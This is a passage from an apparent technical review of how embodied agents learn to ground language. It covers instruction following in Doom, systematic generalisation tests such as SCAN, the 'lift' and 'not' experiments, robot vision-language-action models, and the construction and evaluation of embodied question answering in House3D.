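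Chan and colleagues changed the learning method instead of the network. Most early episodes end in failure, which gives the agent little information to learn from, so their method changes the instruction afterwards. If the agent was told to go to the armour and walked into a blue torch, a program that can read the game's internal state supplies the instruction "Go to the blue torch", and the agent learns from the episode as a success. The program also supplies an instruction that the agent did not fulfil, with a reward of 0. With this method, a gated agent reached 83% on trained instructions in the hard layout after 16 million frames. The rerun of the original had needed about nine times as many frames to reach 73%. With seven objects in a larger room, the agent reached 80%, compared with 8% for the same learner without relabelling.

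In one of their control experiments, they replaced each instruction with a code number, so that the inputs for "red torch" and "red pillar" no longer had a word in common. In the seven-object room, this agent also reached 80% on trained instructions. It had learned which objects each number allowed, without any words to ground. A high score on trained instructions is therefore no evidence that an agent understands the separate words, and only the held-out instructions can provide some. On longer instructions that required visiting two objects ("Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar"), however, the code-number agent completed only 24% of trained instructions, compared with 97% for the agent that received words.

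Kurenkov, Maksudov and Khan (2019), in *Task-Oriented Language Grounding for Language Input...*, tested gating in a flat grid where the difficulty was getting the order of visits right, as in "Go to the red, go to the blue, but first go to the green". Gating had no consistent advantage over concatenation, and neither got much above 20% on instructions longer than those in training. They suspect that gating helps when an instruction lists several attributes of one object, as the Doom instructions do.

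Some later work on this kind of room doesn't use language. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) compares reward schemes in a Doom room with two objects, and gives the agent the target's identity directly. In *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents*, Chaplot (2021) classed the Doom task as short-range navigation and, for larger spaces, moved to systems that build an explicit map and plan over it.

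### Do the four wrong objects force the agent to use every word?

Chaplot and colleagues chose the four wrong objects at random, so whether an episode tests a given word depends on chance. If the instruction is "Go to the green pillar" and the room contains no other pillar, an agent that ignores "green" will succeed anyway.

The list of instructions shows how often this should happen. It implies 18 objects, the same number that the slides give: six torches (tall and short, in red, green and blue), four pillars (tall and short, in red and green), three keycards, three skull keys and two suits of armour. For "green pillar", two of the 18 are correct. If the program draws the four wrong objects evenly from the other 16, without repeats, an agent that walks perfectly but uses only some of the words would score as follows:

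| Instruction | Word ignored | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Green pillar | "green" | 77% |
| Green pillar | "pillar" | 67% |
| Tall green torch | "tall" | 88% |
| Tall green torch | "green" | 78% |
| Tall green torch | "tall" and "green" | 54% |

An agent that never learned what "tall" means would thus lose only about 12 points on "tall green torch", because the short green torch is in the room less than a quarter of the time. The hard-layout scores of 83% and 73% are too high for an agent that uses only one word per phrase, but they are consistent with one that handles colour and type well and mostly ignores size. Chaplot and colleagues show one episode in which the agent passes a tall green torch on its way to the short one, but a single episode is only limited evidence that it uses size words at least sometimes.

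Adding more random objects makes near misses more common. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, with one, four or seven randomly chosen distractors on a table. Earlier models' success rate fell below 10% as the clutter grew, although the robots also had to pick up the object and place it correctly.

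A more reliable method is to choose the wrong objects to suit the instruction, as Hermann and colleagues did with their pink striped ladder. Two later tests in flat grid worlds made this a rule. In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), a command that mentions "the small yellow square" always comes with a larger yellow square in the scene. *ReaSCAN* (2021) changes one detail of the command and adds the object that the altered command would refer to, so a system that overlooks the detail has a plausible wrong target.

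The same rule would be easy to apply in Doom. If every "green pillar" episode included a red pillar and a green torch, an agent that ignored either word would succeed at most 50% of the time. The published scores don't provide this information because they don't separate episodes that happened to contain a near miss from those that didn't.

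## Do the agents learn what words mean, or only the combinations they were trained on?

Chan and colleagues' agent did well on trained instructions with code numbers in place of words, so only phrases left out of training can show whether an agent understands the individual words. Between 2017 and 2019, a group at DeepMind ran such tests in several simulated rooms, using verbs and the word "not" as well as colours and shapes.

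### Systematicity, and networks that failed to show it

Cognitive scientists call the ability to recombine known parts *systematicity*. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even without having heard it. They argued that neural networks cannot account for this because they only learn associations. A systematic agent that had learned to find a pencil and to lift a mug would be able to lift a pencil at the first attempt. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) treats systematicity as a matter of degree, since people are not perfectly systematic either, and examines which conditions make a network more systematic.

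Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, found neural networks far from systematic on a text-only task. In their data set, SCAN, a network has to translate each of 20,910 commands, built from 13 words, into a list of actions. "Jump opposite left" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump". They trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, and varied which commands they held back from training.

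| Commands held back for the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action lists than any in training | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", which training included only on its own | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", which training included only on its own | 1.2% |

The network could use "turn left" in new combinations because the turning action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so it had produced that action in many contexts. It had produced the jumping action in only one. When Lake and Baroni added 8 combined commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the others rose to 38%. It was 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. They suspect people would need no such examples. Even the networks that did well made strange errors. One carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but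 got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

Other researchers disputed how much this shows. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that a follow-up study that rearranged familiar words, as in "jump around right", found considerably more evidence of systematic behaviour but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

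SCAN has no scene, so a network can pass or fail it without linking any word to an object, whereas the DeepMind experiments include a scene.

### Learning 59 words in a room with two objects

Hermann and colleagues put their agent in a room, equally far from two objects, and gave it a one-word instruction that described only one of them. The 59 possible words named shapes, colours, surface patterns, relative sizes ("larger") and relative shades ("darker"). The agent received a reward for choosing the right object and an equal penalty for choosing the wrong one.

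With reward as its only signal, the agent learned nothing in millions of episodes. The researchers then gave the network extra things to predict, so that it could also learn from the many steps that brought no reward:

- Image prediction: given the current image and the action the agent takes, the network predicts the next image.
- Word prediction: given the current image alone, the network predicts the word in the instruction.

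Both predictions use the same vision layers as the agent's policy, so the agent can also use what these layers learn to choose actions. Word prediction can work because a room in a "pencil" episode always contains a pencil, while the other object varies, so over many episodes the word appears with pencils more reliably than with anything else. The agent that learned fastest made both predictions and was also trained to predict rewards and re-estimate the value of past situations.

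This agent therefore learned to link words and images partly through an exercise that resembles captioning. Other agents have learned from reward alone, including the Doom agent with gated attention and the agent in Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*. Hill and colleagues' agent learned 56 words in the same simulator that Hermann and colleagues used. It started at one end of a small room with both objects at the other end. Adding a reward prediction exercise made it learn faster.

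In both studies, the researchers trained 16 copies of each agent with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate, and plotted the average of the best five. The curves therefore show how well each agent can perform with suitable settings, but not how many of the other 11 copies learned anything.

### New phrases, and why the wrong object matters

To test new combinations, Hermann and colleagues trained an agent on single words and on colour–shape phrases such as "blue ladder", and held back a small set of phrases. Judging by their word lists, these appear to have been the 20 phrases that pair red, magenta, grey or purple with an ice lolly, ladder, mug, pencil or suitcase, so the agent could meet "blue ladder" in training but not "red ladder". (The paper puts the held-out share at about 10%, but 20 phrases would be 4% of the 520 possible ones.) The agent understood the held-out phrases.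 A second agent, trained only on two-word phrases, also understood them and learned to do so in fewer episodes. It must have worked out which part of "blue ladder" referred to the colour.

In the test episodes, the wrong object also came from the held-out phrases. If it had been a familiar blue chair, the agent could have gone to the red ladder simply because it had never seen one. But as in the Doom room, the agent could still find a red ladder beside a grey mug using only "red" or only "ladder".

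The table shows how well an agent would do if it walked perfectly but understood only one of the two words. The top row assumes that the program is equally likely to draw the wrong object from any of the other 19 held-out phrases.

| Wrong objects in the room | Knows only shapes | Knows only colours | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, any other held-out combination | 92% | 89% | 50% |
| One that shares either the target's colour or its shape, equally often | 75% | 75% | 50% |
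| Two, one sharing the colour and one sharing the shape | 50% | 50% | 33% |

Under the loosest design, an agent could score 90% while understanding only one word of each phrase. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a wrong object that matched the target in either colour or shape, so the agent needed both words. It scored 97% on held-out phrases, well above the 75% expected from an agent that understood only one word. This is much better evidence that the agent combines colour and shape, although the test covered only four phrases, made from two held-out colours and two held-out shapes.

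The same principle applies to comparative words. Hermann and colleagues trained an agent on "larger" and "smaller" with ten shapes, including chairs, guitars and hats, and tested it on five others, including ladders and mugs. The two objects in the room always had the same shape, so the agent had to choose by size. It was almost perfect on the new shapes. "Lighter" and "darker" carried over less well from seven training colours to red, magenta, grey and purple. The agent did clearly better than chance on these but made mistakes. The researchers suggest that a few examples give too little information about how people's idea of "darker" relates to the red, green and blue values of a pixel. Size is probably an easier cue, since the larger of two ladders at the same distance fills more of the picture.

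Yu and colleagues tested their agent in a 2D maze, much as Chaplot, Lee and colleagues did in Doom, on commands containing words that had appeared in training only as answers to questions. The agent succeeded on 85.2% of these commands and on 84.3% of commands with new combinations, compared with 90.5% in normal testing. They designed their network to use the same component to recognise "watermelon" as an answer and as part of a command. The result is therefore evidence for that design, and five alternative designs did worse.

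### Learning gets faster once the agent knows some words

Hermann and colleagues measured how fast three agents learned 20 new shape words, such as "banana", "cow" and "saxophone". One agent had already learned 20 other shape words, one knew only "ball" and "tv", and one started from scratch. The agent that knew two words learned much faster than the one that started from scratch, which means that much of early training goes into learning to see and move. The agent that knew 20 words learned even faster.

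Hermann and colleagues conclude that knowing words helps an agent learn more of them. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the agent that knew 20 words had also practiced telling shapes apart more, which would help it learn the name of a new shape even if the old ones had never been named.

Hill, Clark and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which word learning started slowly and then suddenly sped up, as it does in toddlers. They also found that an agent learned 40 shape words sooner if it started with two, then moved on to five and ten, than if it was given all 40 at once.

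The agents needed a sequence of lessons to learn harder tasks. In one of Hermann and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to fetch an object from the room with a given floor colour. It needed four lessons with increasingly large layouts or vocabularies, and it solved each one only if it had mastered the one before. Another agent had to follow a mixture of instructions, including "pick the red object next to the green object". It failed when its training began in two rooms joined by a corridor, but succeeded there after first training in a single room.

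Instructions like that one depend on word order, since swapping "red" and "green" changes the target. In tasks where order didn't matter, Hermann and colleagues added up the codes for the words, which gives the same result in either order. For this task they needed a network that processes the words in sequence.

### Does a new word refer to a colour or a shape?

Some training episodes leave a word's meaning ambiguous. If an agent hears "dax" only when the target is a black pencil, it could take the word to mean "black", "pencil" or "black pencil" and earn full reward in each case. Children in this position tend to assume that a new word refers to shape.

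Hill, Clark and colleagues adapted the classic experiment on children. They taught an agent a set of ordinary words along with "dax", then said "dax" in a room that contained a blue pencil and a black fork. The agent had never met the colour blue or the shape of a fork, so its choice showed which property it had attached to the word. The answer depended on the other words in training:

| Colour words taught | Shape words taught | How the agent understood "dax" |
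|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Mostly as a colour |
| 8 | 8 | Mostly as a colour |
| 0 | 20 | Mostly as a shape |

Hill, Clark and colleagues suggest that the agent favours colour in the balanced case because it receives colour directly in the pixel values but has to work out shape from many pixels. An earlier study found a shape preference in similar vision networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hill and colleagues attribute that preference to the labels, which distinguish far more shapes than colours, rather than to the type of network. They suggest that children's preference for shape may also partly reflect the words children hear, since shape words are common in speech to American children.

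The experiment shows that agents with perfect training scores can learn different meanings for the same word. Two agents could both fetch the black pencil every time they are asked for a "dax", yet differ in which other objects they apply the word to.

To look inside the network, the researchers also added a component that weights different parts and layers of the vision system according to the instruction. The network relied mostly on the early layers for colour and shade words, and more on the later layers, which detect more complex patterns, for shape words. Agents trained on direction words such as "left" relied less on vision overall. The component's weights depend on what the agent sees as well as on the words, whereas the gates in the Doom agent depend only on the words. The weights are therefore more direct evidence that the network processes a scene differently for different kinds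 of words.

### Lifting, putting and "not"

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues extended the tests from nouns and adjectives to verbs. Their agent was in a room with simulated physics, built in the Unity game engine, and had 26 actions for moving, looking, gripping and turning objects. To "find a helicopter", the agent had to come within two metres of it and keep looking at it without lifting it. To "lift a helicopter", the agent had to hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds.

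The agent learned to find 43 kinds of object but to lift only 31 of them. It was then tested on lifting the other 12, which included a helicopter, a vase and a bus, with one other object in the room, and it did so almost perfectly. In another version, every lifting instruction in training named a colour, such as "lift a green object", but the agent could still follow "lift a pencil".

Putting was harder, because the agent had to choose the right object and destination, carry the object over obstacles such as the headboard, and let go gently. The agent learned to lift every object, but to place only some of them on a bed or a tray. When told to put one of ten objects it had only learned to lift on the bed or the tray, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

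The researchers point out that control in this room is far simpler than in the real world, and that the agent lifts every object in much the same way. An agent that has learned "find a vase" and "lift a mug" therefore only has to combine them to carry out "lift a vase". This makes the room useful for testing word combination, because a failure could not be due to difficulty handling vases.

The agents did worst with "not". In a room with two objects, "find a not box" meant going to whichever object was not a box. All the agents learned to find every object, but they practised "not" with only some of the words and were tested on it with eight others.

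| Words practised with "not" | Success on practised words | Success on new words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Guessing would give 50%. The agent that had practised six words scored lower because it tended to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects it had practised with, which gives no rule for a new word. An agent could reach the 78% score by applying the rule correctly only 56% of the time and guessing otherwise. Still, the score rises steeply with vocabulary, which resembles Lake and Baroni's finding that "jump" began to combine with other words after a few dozen examples.

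*Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that agents generalised "not" well after training on only 20 negated instructions, with the same type of vision network that had generalised poorly with 40. It attributes the difference to overfitting, and says that agents stop interpreting "not" correctly for new objects only after they begin to fit their training set too closely. If so, the length of training matters as well as the number of words, and a test at the end of a long run can miss an ability the agent had earlier.

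### What the agent sees changes how well it generalises

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues then asked why their agents recombined words when Lake and Baroni's networks had not. They rebuilt the putting task as a flat grid seen from above. In both the original and the grid version, the agent practised putting three objects on a bed, learned to lift seven others, and then had to put those seven on the bed. They trained five copies of the agent in each condition.

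| World | Success in training | Success with the seven new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, whole room in a fixed view | 99% | 40% |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99% | 63% |

Centring the view accounts for nearly all of the difference. In a centred view, the same situation, such as a bed two squares to the left, always produces the same image, whereas in a fixed view it produces a different image for each of the 81 squares the agent can be in. The agent scored 64% when the researchers enlarged the centred view to show the whole room, so most of the gain did not come from hiding parts of the room, which might have forced the agent to remember more. In the fixed view, making the agent visible underneath the object it was carrying did not help (38%).

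The gap between the centred grid and the 3D room is too small to be meaningful, given how much the copies differed. The number of practice objects seems to matter at least as much as the viewpoint, because the agent in the earlier putting experiment practised with about 20 objects and scored above 90% in the same kind of 3D room. With colours and shapes, the advantage of 3D over the fixed grid (97% against 91%) was also too small to be sure of.

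Hill, Lampinen and colleagues next compared the acting agent with a classifier that had almost the same network but did not move. The classifier received the first frame of an episode and an instruction such as "find a red ball", and had to predict whether the target was on the left or the right. On held-out colour–shape phrases, it scored 80% and the agent scored 100%. They attribute the difference to the variety of views the agent gets as it moves, which works like extra training data.

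That explanation is plausible, but several things changed at once. The agent also saw the objects from close up, and the classifier made more mistakes even on its training phrases (95% correct). A classifier trained on many images from the agent's route would show whether the benefit comes from acting or only from the extra images.

A final control compared agents with and without language. Each grid held four objects of one type and four of another, such as red squares and red circles. The agent earned a point for each object of the correct type, and the episode ended if it touched the wrong type. One agent received the name of the correct type. The other had to choose a type at random and, if it earned a point, collect the rest of that type. The researchers counted only the episodes in which the first choice was correct, and tested both agents on colour–shape combinations that were new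 to them.

The agent without language did somewhat worse than the agent with language in both training and testing, but its performance dropped by about as much between the two, and the gap between the agents shrank with more training. The agent without language handled new combinations of colour and shape without any words to combine. Part of the success on a phrase like "red ladder" may therefore come from a visual system that can handle red ladders, with language needed only to link the two words to that combination. Tests of "lift" and "not" are better evidence of whether agents learn what words mean, because the image doesn't show whether the agent should find the vase, lift it or avoid it.

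### Later agents that learned pairings instead of words

More recent studies show that an agent-centred view is not enough for agents to handle new combinations when the training data are narrow. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) trained agents to copy demonstrations in a grid world where each agent saw only its surroundings. The agents succeeded about 15–17% of the time on colour–shape combinations that the demonstrations did not include. Agents that also saw flawed demonstrations, with feedback on each mistake, reached 68–72%. Feedback worked about equally well as a number or as a sentence, such as a remark that the agent had picked up the wrong object.

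But these agents received feedback during the test, so part of the gain may come from being corrected. When the researchers withheld the feedback, the performance of agents that relied on sentences alone collapsed. Agents that had trained on both kinds of feedback, and had learned to predict it, kept 70–80% of their performance.

Models that control robots can fail badly on new combinations of familiar words. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) further trained three large pretrained models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The training used four simulated tasks, each of which was to put a cube on the plate of the same colour. The models then succeeded 99–100% of the time on those tasks, but only 1–8% of the time on 12 tasks that mixed the colours, such as putting the yellow cube on the green plate. Training that changed less of each model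 raised one model's success rate on the mixed tasks to 46% but left the other two below 3%.

As with "dax", the training demonstrations fit both "put the cube on the plate I name" and "put the cube on the plate that matches its color" equally well. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, one model controlling a physical robot picked up the correct cube but put it on the blue plate. Yang and colleagues call this a *vision shortcut*, because the model works out what to do from the picture and largely ignores the instruction.

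Their remedy keeps the picture but changes the instruction to one of the missing combinations. It then uses a demonstration of the same step in another task to teach the model what to do next. Success on the mixed colours rose to 64–84% in simulation, and from 9 to 43 out of 60 attempts on the physical robot. This training included the mixed instructions, though without demonstrations, so these scores are not comparable to those of an agent that first encounters a phrase in the test.

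Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, asked which part of the behaviour breaks down. They split success at each stage of a task into two probabilities:

P(success) = P(reaches the right object) × P(completes the action, having reached it)

Five robot models succeeded on 86–98% of trained tasks. When the researchers changed one element, such as the target, the destination or the scene, average success fell to between 8.5% and 39%, depending on the model. When they moved the best model's gripper to a suitable position near the correct object and let the model continue alone, it grasped the object 96% of the time, compared with 65% without this help. On a physical robot, more extensive help of this kind raised success on recombined tasks from 15% to 90%. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to reach the right place, which depends on linking the instruction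 to the right thing.

Pretraining can supply that link if later training does not overwrite it. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) found that a small vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, chose the right objects, destination and order in 95% of simulated scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. After they trained its movements on 40 simple simulated tasks, it succeeded in 29 of 30 trials on physical robots, as many as the much larger GPT-6 Astra.

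A model trained to turn images directly into movements had the opposite weakness. It put a Rubik's cube in a bowl in all three attempts. When told to put the cube behind the bowl, it failed all three times and often put the cube inside.

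## How is an embodied question answering task built?

In embodied question answering (EQA), the agent has to decide when it has seen enough and then give an answer, whereas a go-to-object task ends when the agent touches something. Das and colleagues built their EQA task in House3D and described it in November 2017 and again at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018. Both papers report the same questions and results, but the agent's name changed from "ACT navigator" to PACMAN, short for planner-controller navigation module. Later papers use a larger set of questions that the group released in June 2018, so their scores are not comparable with those in the first two papers.

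### A small program writes each question

Das and colleagues wrote programs that turn House3D's labels for rooms and objects into questions with known answers. Each question type has a template and a short sequence of operations:

- *select* fetches a list of rooms or objects from the labels.
- *unique* keeps only those that occur exactly once. (The 2018 paper renames it *singleton*.)
- *blacklist* removes objects that do not suit the question type, such as very small ones.
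- *query* puts each remaining item into the template and reads the answer from the labels.

Take the template "What room is the [object] located in?" and an invented house with a piano in the living room, a television in the bedroom, air conditioners in the living room and the kitchen, and a light switch in the hall. The program runs as follows:

1. select(objects) returns the piano, the television, both air conditioners and the light switch.
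2. unique(objects) removes the air conditioners, because a question about "the air conditioner" would have two right answers.
3. blacklist(location) removes the light switch, which is too small to make out easily.
4. query(location) produces two questions, one about the piano (answer: living room) and one about the television (answer: bedroom).

Das and colleagues defined nine question types, which differ in what must be unique for the question to make sense.

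| Type | Template | Must be unique | In EQA v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | What room is the [object] located in? | Object in the house | Yes |
| Colour | What color is the [object]? | Object in the house | Yes |
| Colour in a room | What color is the [object] in the [room]? | Room, and object in that room | Yes |
| Preposition | What is on/above/below/next to the [object] in the [room]? | Room, and object in that room | Yes |
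| Existence | Is there a [object] in the [room]? | Room | No |
| Logical | Is there a [A] and a [B] in the [room]? | Room | No |
| Count | How many [objects] in the [room]? | Room | No |
| Room count | How many [rooms] in the house? | Nothing | No |
| Distance | Is the [A] closer to the [B] than to the [C] in the [room]? | Room, and objects in that room | No |

Some question types needed extra rules. Labels list only what a house contains, so a program that generates questions from them would never produce an existence question with the answer "no". Das and colleagues therefore also ask about objects that are missing from a room, such as a piano in a living room, if rooms of that type in other houses contain them. Distance questions compare two distances, which must differ by at least two metres.

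The experiments used only the four question types marked in the last column, a set called EQA v1. Each of these questions concerns a single object, so the shortest path to that object can serve as an expert demonstration. EQA v1 leaves out the questions that most need memory, such as "How many bedrooms in the house?", because they have no single correct route to copy.

### Which houses and questions stayed in

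Das and colleagues kept only houses whose layout all three reviewers rated as realistic, and which had 300 to 800 square metres of floor and at least one kitchen, living room, dining room and bedroom. The dataset has 5,281 questions in 767 houses, with 643 houses for training, 67 for validation (checking progress during development) and 57 for the final test. No house appears in more than one group, so an agent cannot answer a test question by remembering the colour of a sofa it saw in training.

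The test questions are set in houses that don't appear in training. The 4,246 training questions use only 147 different sentences, each asked in about 29 houses on average, and the test questions use 105. No word combinations, such as "piano" with "living room", were deliberately held out for the test, whereas Chaplot and colleagues held out colour–object pairs in Doom. A good score would be evidence that the agent can cope with an unfamiliar house, but not that it can combine familiar words in a new way.

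An agent could also score well by learning which answers are common. Refrigerators are nearly always in kitchens, so "kitchen" is a safe answer to a question about where the refrigerator is. To limit this, Das and colleagues looked at each question across all the houses where it applies and measured how evenly the answers were spread, using *normalised entropy*:

H = −(Σ p_i log p_i) / log K

Here p_i is the share of houses in which answer i is correct, and K is the number of possible answers. H is 0 if the answer is the same in every house and 1 if all the answers are equally common. Das and colleagues dropped every question with H below 0.5. They also dropped questions that applied to fewer than four houses, because so few cases give an unreliable estimate of H.

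The formula above is the usual way to normalise entropy, but neither the paper nor its supplement specifies what K counts, which greatly affects which questions are kept. Suppose that 20 houses each have exactly one refrigerator, 16 of them in the kitchen and four in the dining room. If K counts only the two answers that occur, H is 0.72 and the question is kept, although an agent that always answers "kitchen" is right 80% of the time. If K counts all 12 room types that questions can name, H is 0.20 and the question is removed. In general, a question could be kept with the same answer in up to 89% of houses under the first count, and in up to about 73% under the second.

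The rule removes only the most predictable questions. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) reports that enough bias remained for systems to perform well without seeing any images. The rule also removed most of the preposition questions, because what lies on or next to an object is often easy to guess. Those that remain make up only 2.9% of EQA v1, and nearly all the other questions ask about colour or location.

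### An agent that walks first and answers afterwards

PACMAN has one part that moves and another that answers questions. Both use the same vision network, which Das and colleagues first trained on 100,000 House3D images to reproduce the image, estimate the depth of each pixel, and name the category of object it belongs to. The network named the right category for about 76% of pixels overall, but for only 25% when each of the 191 categories counted equally. Large surfaces such as walls probably account for much of the 76%. Later training did not change this network, so the agent had to find objects such as pianos and dishwashers with what the network had already learned.

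The moving part splits each decision between a *planner* and a *controller*. The planner picks one of four actions (forward, turn left, turn right or stop), and the controller decides whether to repeat it:

a_t, h_t ← PLNR(h_{t−1}, I_t, Q, a_{t−1})

c_t ← CTRL(h_t, a_t, I)

In the first line, the planner takes its memory h from the previous decision, the current image I_t, the question Q and its last action, and produces a new action a_t and an updated memory. In the second, the controller takes the newest image I after each step and outputs 1 to repeat the action or 0 to return control to the planner. Control also returns to the planner once the action has been repeated five times.

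A forward step covers up to 25 centimetres and a turn covers 9 degrees, so facing a doorway directly to the left takes ten turns. A planner without a controller would have to choose "turn left" ten times, but PACMAN's planner can do it with two choices. Fewer choices make learning easier because the reward at the end of a walk is divided among fewer decisions.

When the planner chooses to stop, or after 100 actions, the *answering module* takes over. It compares the question with each of the last five images and gives each image a weight:

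w_i = exp(I_i · Q) / Σ_j exp(I_j · Q)

I_i and Q are lists of numbers that describe image i and the question. The dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. An image that matches the question better gets more weight. The module combines the weighted images with the question and produces a probability for each of 172 possible answers, which include colours, rooms and objects.

Five consecutive images cover at most a metre of walking or 36 degrees of turning. If the agent passes the piano and stops in the next room, the answering module has no image of the piano. This design is reasonable for questions about one object, but an agent using it could not count the bedrooms in a house.

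### Learning the route, then learning from the answer

In the first stage of training, the navigator and the answering module learn separately from shortest paths. The navigator learns to predict the next action on the path. Das and colleagues started it ten steps from the target and moved the starting point ten steps further back after each pass through the data, because it did not learn well without this gradual increase. The answering module learns to answer the question from the last five images of each path.

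Each part works well on the shortest path, but the navigator strays from it, as imitation learners tend to, and may then stop with a view that is no use for answering. In the second stage, Das and colleagues therefore left the answering module fixed and let the navigator learn by trial and error from two rewards:

- 5 points if the agent chooses to stop and the answer is correct;
- 0.005 times the reduction in distance to the target, for each forward step.

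If distance is measured in metres, as it is in the results, walking ten metres closer earns 0.05 points, a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer. So the agent learns mainly from whether its answer was right. It gets the same 5 points for a lucky guess made while facing a wall, and it loses no points for taking extra steps.

### What the first version found

Das and colleagues started each agent 10, 30 or 50 actions from the target and measured navigation and answering separately. Their main navigation measures were the final distance to the target and the *distance gained*, the starting distance minus the final distance. They also recorded the closest the agent came to the target, how often it entered or finished in the target's room, and how often it chose to stop.

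The metric for answering was *mean rank*. The agent orders all 172 answers by probability, and its rank for a question is the position of the correct answer. A perfect agent would have a mean rank of 1, and random ordering would average 86.5.

Four simpler navigators served as baselines. Two had no memory and acted on the last five images, and two were recurrent networks with memory. Only one of each kind received the question. The table gives results for starts 10, 30 and 50 actions from the target, in that order, on the original 529 test questions. The human navigators were online workers who steered the agent on a subset of these questions.

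| Navigator | Distance gained (metres) | Finished in the target's room | Mean rank of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, no question | −1.44 / −1.09 / −0.31 | 50% / 49% / 47% | 3.18 / 3.56 / 3.31 |
| Memory, no question | −1.10 / −0.74 / −0.07 | 55% / 53% / 44% | 3.35 / 3.07 / 3.55 |
| No memory, with question | −0.94 / −0.63 / −0.06 | 52% / 51% / 45% | 3.17 / 3.54 / 3.37 |
| Memory, with question | −0.48 / −0.59 / −0.06 | 63% / 53% / 45% | 3.11 / 3.39 / 3.31 |
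| PACMAN, imitation only | 0.16 / 0.15 / 0.12 | 58% / 54% / 45% | 3.09 / 3.13 / 3.25 |
| PACMAN, then reward | −1.05 / −0.52 / 0.01 | 57% / 56% / 45% | 3.13 / 2.99 / 3.22 |
| Human | 0.44 / 1.62 / 2.85 | 86% / 86% / 86% | n/a |
| Shortest path | 0.85 / 2.78 / 4.86 | n/a | 3.21 / 3.21 / 3.21 |

Every baseline finished farther from the target than it started, which Das and colleagues take as confirmation that the task is hard. The starting points also contribute to this result. An agent that starts 10 actions away is only about 65 centimetres from the object, judging by its final distance and how much that distance changed, so moving can bring it only slightly closer but can take it much farther away. The two navigators without memory could not choose to stop, so they kept moving for 100 actions.

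PACMAN trained by imitation alone always chose to stop, and it ended slightly closer to the target from every starting distance. After learning from reward, it stopped in only 24–32% of episodes. It came closer to the target at some point than the imitation-only version did, but often went past it. Das and colleagues suggest adding a small penalty for each action.

The answers hardly depended on the route. The correct answer had a mean rank between 2.99 and 3.56 whichever navigator chose the route, and 3.21 when the answering module received the shortest path. From 30 actions away, the memory agent that never received the question finished 0.74 metres farther from the target than it started, yet its mean rank of 3.07 was better than the shortest path's 3.21. Reward-trained PACMAN had only a small lead in answering at 30 and 50 actions, and the imitation-only version did better at 10, though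 Das and colleagues describe the reward-trained version as the most accurate at answering.

Das and colleagues suggest that the result on perfect routes was disappointing because a shortest path leads right up to the object, which may not be the best place to answer from. When a dishwasher fills the view, it is hard to tell what room it is in. People stopped sooner, as soon as they could see the answer, yet the answering module did worse on human routes (3.51) than on shortest paths (3.26). Das and colleagues attribute this to training, since the module had learned only from close-up views and the human ones were more cluttered. Other possible causes are the weak vision network and an answering module that relies mostly on the question.

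The figures for perfect routes also need some caution, because they imply that an agent placed 50 actions from the target started 4.9 metres away, whereas the trained agents' figures imply about 2.8 metres. Ecosyste.ms' *EmbodiedQA*, a copy of the notes that accompany the code, records that some original shortest paths were inaccurate and that the group later replaced them, which may explain the mismatch.

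### Neural modular control on the larger dataset

According to the same notes, the June 2018 release also changed the answers to colour questions from numeric codes to names such as "brown". *Neural Modular Control for Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2018) attributes the growth of the dataset to these new labels. Its training, validation and test sets contain 8,887 questions in total, in 774 houses. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) counts 8,985 questions, also in 774 houses. Both papers report *accuracy*, the percentage of questions for which the agent's top answer is correct, which is easier to interpret than mean rank.

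Neural modular control keeps PACMAN's vision network and answering module but replaces its navigator. PACMAN's planner chooses movements, while the new *master policy* chooses among subgoals that a person can read:

- exit-room, when there is only one way to go;
- find-room, with the name of a room, when the agent has to choose between doors;
- find-object, with the name of an object, which succeeds if the agent stops within 75 centimetres of it;
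- answer.

With 12 room names and 50 object names, this makes 64 subgoals. Smaller networks, called *sub-policies*, carry out the movements. The same network looks for pianos and chairs but receives a different list of numbers for each word, so practice at finding pianos also helps it find chairs.

The researchers made demonstrations by cutting each shortest path wherever it crossed from one room to another. For "What color is the fireplace?", an agent that starts in a bedroom and walks through the hall to the living room gets the plan exit-room, find-room (living), find-object (fireplace), answer. The master policy first learns to copy these plans, and the sub-policies separately learn to copy the movements. Both then learn from reward. The master policy gets 1 point for a correct answer, and a sub-policy gets 1 point for finishing its subgoal, plus credit for getting closer. Early episodes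 can begin anywhere along the expert's path, and as the agent improves, training drops the starting points nearest the goal.

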